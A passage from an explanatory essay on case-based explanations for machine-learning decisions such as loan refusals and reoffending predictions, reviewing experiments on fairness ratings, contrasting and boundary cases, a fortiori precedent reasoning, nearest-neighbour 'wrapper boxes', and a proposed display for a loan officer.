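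Two online experiments then measured these reactions by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". In the first, 325 people each saw 12 decisions. One group received no explanations, and the other four each saw one kind throughout. The kind of explanation affected ratings of fairness only for loans, where the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). It also affected whether people thought the system had considered appropriate factors.

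In the second experiment, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. This time, case-based explanations clearly scored lower than counterfactual ones for the fairness of the process and the choice of factors. For loans, participants given case-based explanations were also less inclined to think the applicant deserved the result.

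Most applicants receive one explanation from one bank, so the first experiment is closer to their situation. Binns and colleagues note that people who apply to several lenders might compare explanations in real life. They also say the ratings may have been influenced by their writing the explanations by hand and by differences in length and format between the kinds of explanation.

Each case-based explanation in this study described only one past customer. Dodge and colleagues tested a stronger version in an experiment on predicting reoffending. Their explanation gave the percentage of exactly matching people whose outcome agreed with the prediction, or described the single nearest neighbour if no one matched exactly. They recruited 160 American crowdworkers, each of whom saw one kind of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale.

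Case-based explanations again received the lowest ratings, but the evidence is weak. After the researchers adjusted for participants' prior attitudes, the differences from feature weights (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08) were just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants complained that the explanations revealed little about how the software worked and that the identical people were too few or too divided. One participant thought it fair to compare people with similar histories, but another asked whether anyone would still be identical "if more things considered".

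### Exposing an unfair prediction

The same experiment tested whether explanations help people notice unfairness. Dodge and colleagues found 23 defendants for whom the model's prediction would have changed if their race alone had been different. Each participant judged two of these predictions and four for which race made no difference. A useful explanation should lead people to rate the predictions that depended on race as less fair.

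Participants did so with every kind of explanation, but the gap was larger with the two local ones (counterfactual and case-based) than with the two global ones (feature weights and demographic). The gap was significantly larger with counterfactual explanations than with feature weights, which were the same for every defendant (p = 0.02). It was also larger with case-based explanations than with feature weights (p = 0.07). The researchers made several such comparisons, so the case-based result could easily be chance and only suggests an advantage for similar cases.

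The two local explanations probably worked in different ways. A counterfactual explanation stated outright that the software would have made the opposite prediction for a defendant of another race. Participants who thought using race was unfair reacted strongly to this, while the one-third who thought it was fair or had no clear view did not.

A case-based explanation gave no such information. People had to match the defendant on race, among other features, to count as identical, so the explanation couldn't show how the software treated people of other races. It could show that the identical people had mixed outcomes. The 23 predictions were all near the model's decision boundary, where the supporting percentage tends to be low, and their average confidence was 52 per cent. Participants could see that the prediction was weak, but not that race had decided it. A defendant near the boundary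 for some harmless reason would have received much the same explanation.

To reveal discrimination, the search would have to find people who match the defendant in everything except race and show what the model predicted for them. The bank could do the same for a refused applicant by comparing her with customers who differ from her only in sex or nationality.

### What a low fairness rating means

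A bank that treated fairness ratings as a measure of quality would avoid case-based explanations. That would be a mistake if people rate these explanations lower because they reveal weak grounds for a decision. In 16 per cent of cases in Dodge and colleagues' data, most of the people with identical features had outcomes that contradicted the prediction, and anyone who saw this had good reason to call the prediction unfair. Feature weights would not have shown this. They also raised the fairness ratings of people who already trusted machine learning, although they were worse at exposing predictions that depended on race.

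Seeing similar cases can also help people notice faulty data. A few of Dodge and colleagues' participants questioned whether the records behind the software were biased, and almost all of those who did had seen case-based or demographic explanations. A refused applicant who suspects the bank's records are faulty has something to contest, even if she rates the decision as less fair.

But a low rating can also result from the explanation rather than the decision. Someone who sees only one customer who defaulted will reasonably find the evidence thin, although the model's estimate is based on far more than that customer. Participants in Binns and colleagues' study who saw a single case could easily have assumed that the decision was based on that case alone, so their low ratings are poor evidence that the decisions were unfair.

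Other participants objected to comparing a defendant with identical people, although the reoffending model never did this. Their objection has some basis, because the model had learned from other people's records, but it applies equally to the feature weights, which received higher ratings.

A low rating is therefore a defect only if it does not match the quality of the decision. People should rate a refusal as less fair when the bank had weak grounds for it, but not when it had strong ones. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, case-based explanations produced a larger gap in ratings between the two sorts of prediction, which is tentative evidence that they help people make this distinction. The lower overall ratings for case-based explanations are not evidence either way.

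Neither experiment involved anyone who had been refused a loan or faced a judge, and neither asked participants to contest a decision. A more direct test would give real applicants different explanations and record who appeals and who wins. If explanations that cite similar cases led more people to appeal against wrong refusals but not against right ones, they would be worth using despite their low fairness ratings.

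## Choosing and presenting cases to fit the decision

Fresz and colleagues doubt that similar cases are specific enough to explain a decision, and think the cases need too much interpretation. Both doubts apply most clearly to a plain list of nearest neighbours. To address them, a bank can choose the cases differently, show more about each one, or change its model so that the cases determine its decisions. None of these changes resolves both doubts on its own, and some resolve one but strengthen the other.

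### The nearest case with the opposite result

One remedy is contrast. The system finds the most similar past customer with the same result and the most similar one with the opposite result, and shows them side by side. With the bank's points model, which recommends approval from 6.5 points upwards, the two searches might return C and D:

| | Present applicant | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €39,000 | €41,000 |
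| Years in the job | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Points | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Model's recommendation | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Outcome | unknown | defaulted | repaid |

The loan officer learns from C alone that someone much like the applicant defaulted. If she also sees D, she learns that the model accepts someone with almost the same income who has five years in the job. Together, the two cases show roughly where the applicant stands in relation to the model's boundary. Dodge complained that ordinary neighbours don't show this. Contrasting cases therefore mainly address the doubt about specificity.

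The bank has to decide what "opposite result" means. Suppose another past customer, F, earned €42,000, had been in his job for two years and repaid, although the model gives him only 5.2 points and would refuse him. F is closer to the applicant than D is. D shows where the model changes its recommendation, while F shows that the model can be wrong about people like the applicant. An officer who reads only "a similar customer with the opposite result" can't tell which kind of case it is.

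Good contrasting cases are also scarce. Poché and colleagues cite the view that a dataset is often too sparse to contain a real person who got the opposite result and differs in only a few features. If the most similar person with the opposite result differs from the applicant in 15 of 40 features, the officer still has to work out which of those differences mattered. There is little evidence that contrasting cases improve decisions. Pathologists asked for similar-looking cases with a different diagnosis, but the people who judged predictions about drink-driving rated counterexamples lowest.

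### Cases between the applicant and the boundary

In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the nearest neighbour may not be the best case to show. They found cases between the present one and the decision boundary more convincing.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, explain the idea with a friend who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. She could mention someone just like you who was over the limit. If she doesn't know of anyone like that, her argument will be stronger if she mentions someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little as you and drunk less, but was still over the limit.

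In Doyle and colleagues' method, an expert draws a curve for each feature and each possible result, showing how convincing a given difference would be. Cummins and Bridge avoid this work by reusing the distance measure that the system already has. Their simplest version has two steps:

1. Find the nearest case on the other side of the boundary. For the loan applicant, this is D.
2. Among the cases with the same result as the present one, choose the case most similar to the one found in step 1.

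For the applicant, the second step might return E, who earned €46,000, had three years in the job and defaulted. The model gives E 6.1 points and would refuse him. A stricter version also requires the chosen case to be closer to the applicant than D is, and E meets that requirement.

The evidence is about which explanations people find convincing. According to Cummins and Bridge, an expert in the earlier work preferred the boundary case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth the neighbour was identical to the case in question. They then used breathalyser data from 127 people in Dublin pubs and asked 30 staff and students which of two explanations convinced them more. Their simplest version beat the expert curves by 27 votes to 2, with one person undecided.

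Every prediction in that test was correct, so the test can't show whether boundary cases help people reject a wrong prediction. They might make wrong predictions more convincing too, as the examples in the insulin experiment probably did. The three versions also found no suitable case for 20 to 41 per cent of the people, and instead returned the nearest case with the same result.

Boundary cases can be less specific to the applicant than nearest neighbours. The method favours cases close to the boundary, so it may return E for many of the refused applicants who earn less than €46,000 and have been in their jobs for under three years. Cummins and Bridge suggest a variant that chooses the suitable case closest to the present one, which should reduce the repetition. They also warn that cases near a boundary are more likely to contain errors. Poché and colleagues point out that if the boundary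 is irregular, a line between two cases may cross it several times, so E may not show how far the refusals extend.

Poché and colleagues also report a finding from psychology that "if only" statements strengthen the causal link people see between two things, while "even if" statements weaken it. An officer who reads that the model would refuse E even though he earned €6,000 more may conclude that income hardly matters, when it provides four of the applicant's five points.

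### A stronger applicant who was also refused

A boundary case may be stronger than the applicant in one respect and weaker in another. To support a refusal, an *a fortiori* argument (from the Latin for "all the more") needs a case in which the bank refused someone at least as strong as the applicant in every relevant respect. The bank would then be inconsistent if it accepted her.

The philosopher John Horty turned this form of argument into a formal theory of precedent, which van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, applied to the data from which models learn. Each feature has a direction, meaning that one end of its scale favours one result. A past case *G* with result *s* settles a new case *F* if, for every feature *d*,

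G(d) ≤ₛ F(d)

The symbol ≤ₛ means "favours *s* no more than". On every feature, the new case must therefore favour the result at least as much as the past case did.

For the loan, suppose everyone agrees that higher income and longer service favour approval and that debts favour refusal. The relevant past decisions can be earlier refusals by officers or, as here, the recommendations that the model gives for past customers:

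| Past customer | Income | Years in the job | Debts | Recommendation | Does it settle the applicant's case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | €46,000 | 3 | none | refuse | Yes. She is weaker on income and service and equal on debts. |
| B | €52,000 | 2 | €60,000 | refuse | No. She is weaker on income but stronger on debts. |
| A | €42,000 | 9 | none | approve | No. He is stronger than she is, so his approval doesn't help her. |

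If the bank compared only income and service, B would also count as a stronger applicant whom the model refuses. But the argument from B fails once the bank also compares debts, because B is worse on that point. One such difference is enough to defeat the argument, so the officer doesn't have to weigh B's debts against his higher income.

This form mainly addresses the doubt about interpretation, but only if people agree on which features favour a decision and which count against it, and they may not. A longer loan has lower monthly payments, which favours approval, but it also leaves more time for the borrower to lose her job. A feature's direction can also depend on other features. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested an invented welfare benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital had to be nearby if the spouse was an inpatient and far away if the spouse was an outpatient, so distance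 had no fixed direction.

Van Woerkom and colleagues used statistical methods to choose the directions. Two methods gave the same direction for every numerical feature in the welfare data except distance, which was almost irrelevant under both. Yet the share of cases that didn't conflict with any precedent was 71.1 per cent with one method and 48.5 per cent with the other. When the team removed distance and two other features without a fixed direction and relabelled the data to match, no conflicts remained. A bank should therefore have people check each direction, even for features that seem unimportant.

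The argument also works much better with past decisions than with past outcomes. In records of 5,873 American defendants, only 8 per cent of cases were free of conflict when the recorded result was whether the person reoffended. One person who reoffended was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences and a minor charge. By the *a fortiori* rule, her case implied that nearly 5,000 others would reoffend, but about 2,300 of them did not. When van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and number of earlier offences and replaced the outcomes with the decisions of a sensible risk rule, all the conflicts disappeared.

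A bank that used outcomes would have the same problem with the man who earned €150,000, had twenty years in his job and defaulted. His application was stronger than almost every other, so his default would seem to justify almost every refusal. But the model would approve him, so the bank would exclude him if it considered only people the model refuses.

Some cases remain unsettled because no past case is stronger or weaker in every respect. The system can flag these cases as unsettled, whereas a nearest-neighbour search always returns a past case. But even in a settled case, the comparison shows only that a refusal is consistent with past decisions. If the bank was wrong to refuse stronger applicants, it will also be wrong to refuse this one.

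### Letting the cases decide

The remedies so far leave the model alone and search for cases afterwards. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, change how the system makes its final prediction:

1. Train a neural network as usual.
2. Run every training case through it and store the list of numbers from its last hidden layer.
3. Discard the network's own final step, and give the stored lists to a simple model such as nearest neighbours.
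4. For a new case, compute its list, find the *k* nearest stored cases and let them vote.

When a system bases its recommendation on similar past cases, the cases it shows are the ones that produced the result. If it recommends refusing a loan because seven of the ten most similar past borrowers defaulted, the bank can truthfully give those defaults as the reason.

Su and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they replaced the final step of three language models with nearest neighbours. They used two tasks, recognising toxic statements and judging how one sentence relates logically to another. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and sometimes rose. But systems with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. With one of the models, the share of toxic statements that the system caught fell from 73.9 to 68.3 per cent, while a larger share of its warnings were right.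 A bank that saw the same change would have to decide whether to accept missing more future defaulters in return for refusing fewer people who would have repaid.

The explanation is faithful to the wrapper box, but the original network might have decided differently. It also leaves out how the network learned the representation, which depends on all the training cases, not just the ten that vote. The numbers in the hidden layer have no labels, so the officer still can't see why those ten people count as similar.

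A faithful explanation can also contain nothing specific to the case. In another version, Su and colleagues sorted the training data into two or three clusters and gave each new case the label of the nearest cluster. This lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points. If a bank used this method with two clusters, every refused applicant would get the same explanation.

The bank must also not pick which cases to show so that they fit the decision. If a hundred neighbours vote and the screen has room for only ten, most of the nearest ten may disagree with the result. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest set of cases in which the majority agrees with the prediction. That makes the explanation easier to follow but hides the disagreement that a reviewer most needs to see. If the loss of accuracy is acceptable, the bank would do better to let only ten cases vote and show them all.

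### The smallest set of cases that would reverse a decision

When a decision is made by a vote among cases, the bank can also find out which cases the result depends on. Su and colleagues look for a small set of training cases whose removal would reverse a prediction. They rank the cases that share the predicted label from nearest to farthest, remove them in batches until the prediction changes, and then search the removed cases for a smaller set whose removal still changes it.

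When ten neighbours decide by a simple vote, the bank can find the smallest set of files whose removal would reverse the refusal by counting. At least six of the ten voters must be people who repaid. The bank finds the sixth-nearest person who repaid and counts the defaulters who are closer to the applicant. It can keep four of those defaulters and must remove the rest, which means removing three files if there are seven and 50 if there are 54.

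If the set has three cases, the officer can open those files and check them. If all three contain errors or belong to people who differ from the applicant in some decisive way, the vote no longer supports a refusal. The set answers the doubt about specificity better than a list of neighbours does, because it depends on how close this particular vote was. A set of 50 suggests that the refusal doesn't depend on a few bad records.

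Using nearest neighbours, Su and colleagues found a set that worked for each test case. The median set size was 211 for toxic statements, from about 6,900 training cases, and 77.5 for the sentence pairs, from more than half a million. Two earlier methods, designed for logistic regression, succeeded for about 27 per cent of the toxic statements and fewer than 1 per cent of the sentence pairs. Su and colleagues suspect that these methods were badly suited to the data, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of their own.

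No officer will read 211 files to review one loan. The calculation also keeps the network's representation fixed, although training without those files might have changed that representation. A reversed vote doesn't show that the new answer is right, since the bank could reverse a good refusal by deleting enough accurate records.

### Marking the differences

The relevance of even a well-chosen case may not be clear to the user, as Cunningham and Nugent (2009) note in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*. The interface can help by showing how each case differs from the present one and how each difference affects the model's output.

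Estate agents value a house by starting from the price of a similar one, called a comparable, and adjusting it for each difference between the two. *Comparables XAI* has an AI model supply the adjustments, one feature at a time. In one example, the comparable cost $600,000. The house being valued has a smaller living area, which takes off $76,800. It is also in better condition, which adds $2,800, and slightly closer to the city centre, which adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $570,700.

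The bank could do the same with A, who has 8.7 points:

1. Lower his income from €42,000 to €40,000. He now has 8.5 points, and the model still approves.
2. Reduce his service from nine years to two. He now has 5.0 points, and the model refuses.

The officer no longer has to guess which difference between A and the applicant affects the model's decision. The order of the steps can change how much each feature seems to contribute in a neural network, though not in a model that simply adds up points.

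In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries. Those who saw step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors than those who saw the cases alone. Simpler adjustments, which assumed straight-line effects, did not clearly reduce errors, so it matters how well the adjustments follow the model. Errors fell when people saw two cases instead of one, changed little with a third and rose again with a fourth.

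Those participants were estimating an amount, not deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The researchers say the method could work with probabilities for yes-or-no decisions, but they didn't test this in the experiment. Some students in an earlier trial found the display overwhelming. A property professional objected that the houses between the steps are hypothetical and never had a market price. Likewise, nobody knows whether A would have repaid after only two years in his job.

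Another way to mark what matters is to explain a nearest-neighbour decision by features. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that showing the neighbours is impractical when each has hundreds of features. One of the two alternatives they study is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. For a handwritten 4, changing 13 of 784 pixels was enough to make its nearest neighbour a 9.

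A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the result whatever the other features are. For example, a lender might approve people who have a guarantor and also either savings or a permanent contract. It might have one past case for each of the eight possible combinations and copy the decision from the nearest one. For an applicant with none of the three, "no guarantor" is a sufficient reason for refusal, because she would be refused even with savings and a permanent contract. "No savings and no permanent contract" is also sufficient, but it uses two features instead of one.

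Both kinds of explanation are exact for a system that decides by nearest neighbours, so they suit a wrapper box applied to named features, but they are harder to use with a network's unlabelled numbers. They can also take a lot of computation. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest change is manageable for straight-line distance with a small, fixed number of neighbours, but NP-hard if the distance adds up the absolute differences. Barceló and colleagues still computed explanations in under two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, using a single nearest neighbour.

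Marking the differences between cases mostly resolves the doubt about interpretation, but it can't show a difference that the bank never recorded. Hiding minor features would simplify the screen, and Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle with cases of 14 features. But they warn that users may distrust a display that leaves some features out.

### Confidence and missing neighbours

Cases can make a doubtful recommendation look firm. Cummins and Bridge describe a vote in which two cases, each with a similarity of 0.4, outweigh one with a similarity of 0.75, by 0.8 to 0.75. In their view, an explanation that hides such a narrow margin is misleading at best, and dangerous in some fields. They suggest retrieving cases for each of the competing results when the vote is close.

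Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, report a clinical test of a system that advised on patients with bronchiolitis. The system explained its advice with past cases, a text about their relevant aspects and an estimate of its confidence. They conclude that such explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, adds that the text could also mention aspects of a case that made it unsuitable. Showing these weaknesses should make users less likely to mistake the cases for proof.

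The system should also indicate when no close case exists. A raw distance means little to an officer, but the bank can compare the applicant's distance from her nearest neighbour with the same distance for each past customer. If 95 per cent of past customers have a closer neighbour than she does, the screen can show that the bank has no good comparison. Large adjustments are another warning, and one of the property professionals took them as a sign that the comparables weren't similar enough.

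### A display for the loan refusal

A combined display for the applicant could begin with five lines:

- **Recommendation:** refuse, with 5.0 points. Approval starts at 6.5.
- **What would change it:** three more years in the job, or €15,000 more income.
- **Confidence:** estimated risk of default 60 per cent. Of 2,000 past borrowers with a similar estimate, 1,160 defaulted.
- **Ten nearest customers:** the model would refuse eight, of whom seven defaulted and one repaid. It would approve two, who both repaid.
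- **Closeness:** about half of past customers have a closer neighbour than this applicant does.

Three cases follow, with each difference from the applicant converted into points:

| | Applicant | F: refused by the model, but repaid | E: stronger, also refused by the model | D: nearest customer the model approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €42,000 (+0.2) | €46,000 (+0.6) | €41,000 (+0.1) |
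| Years in the job | 2 | 2 (no difference) | 3 (+0.5) | 5 (+1.5) |
| Debts (not used by the model) | none | none | none | none |
| Total points | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Outcome | unknown | repaid | defaulted | repaid |

E replaces C as the case with the same result, because a defaulter who was stronger than the applicant leaves less to interpret than one who was almost identical. The other seven customers can be opened with one click, since a fourth case on the screen might do more harm than good. If the bank decided by a vote among the ten neighbours instead of by points, it could also show the files whose removal would reverse the result.

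The officer can now examine things that the original list of ten people didn't show. She knows that the recommendation depends on length of service as much as on income, so she can check whether "two years" is right. If the applicant had already worked for the same employer for three years through an agency, and the bank counts that time, the applicant reaches 6.5 points and the model approves. The officer can open E's file to see whether he really was stronger. If he had a temporary contract and the applicant has a permanent one, the *a fortiori* argument fails. The officer can also see that the model would have refused F, who repaid. That alone doesn't make the model bad, because about four in ten people with an estimated risk of 60 per cent can be expected to repay.

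She still can't tell whether half a point is the right value for a year in the job, or whether E defaulted through bad luck. The bank chose to lend to all ten customers, so the display contains no information about similar applicants the bank turned away. Another applicant with €41,000 and two years in the job might see the same three customers, but with differences and changes needed for approval that are specific to that applicant. No experiment has yet shown whether officers with such a display would reject more of the wrong refusals or just feel surer about all refusals.
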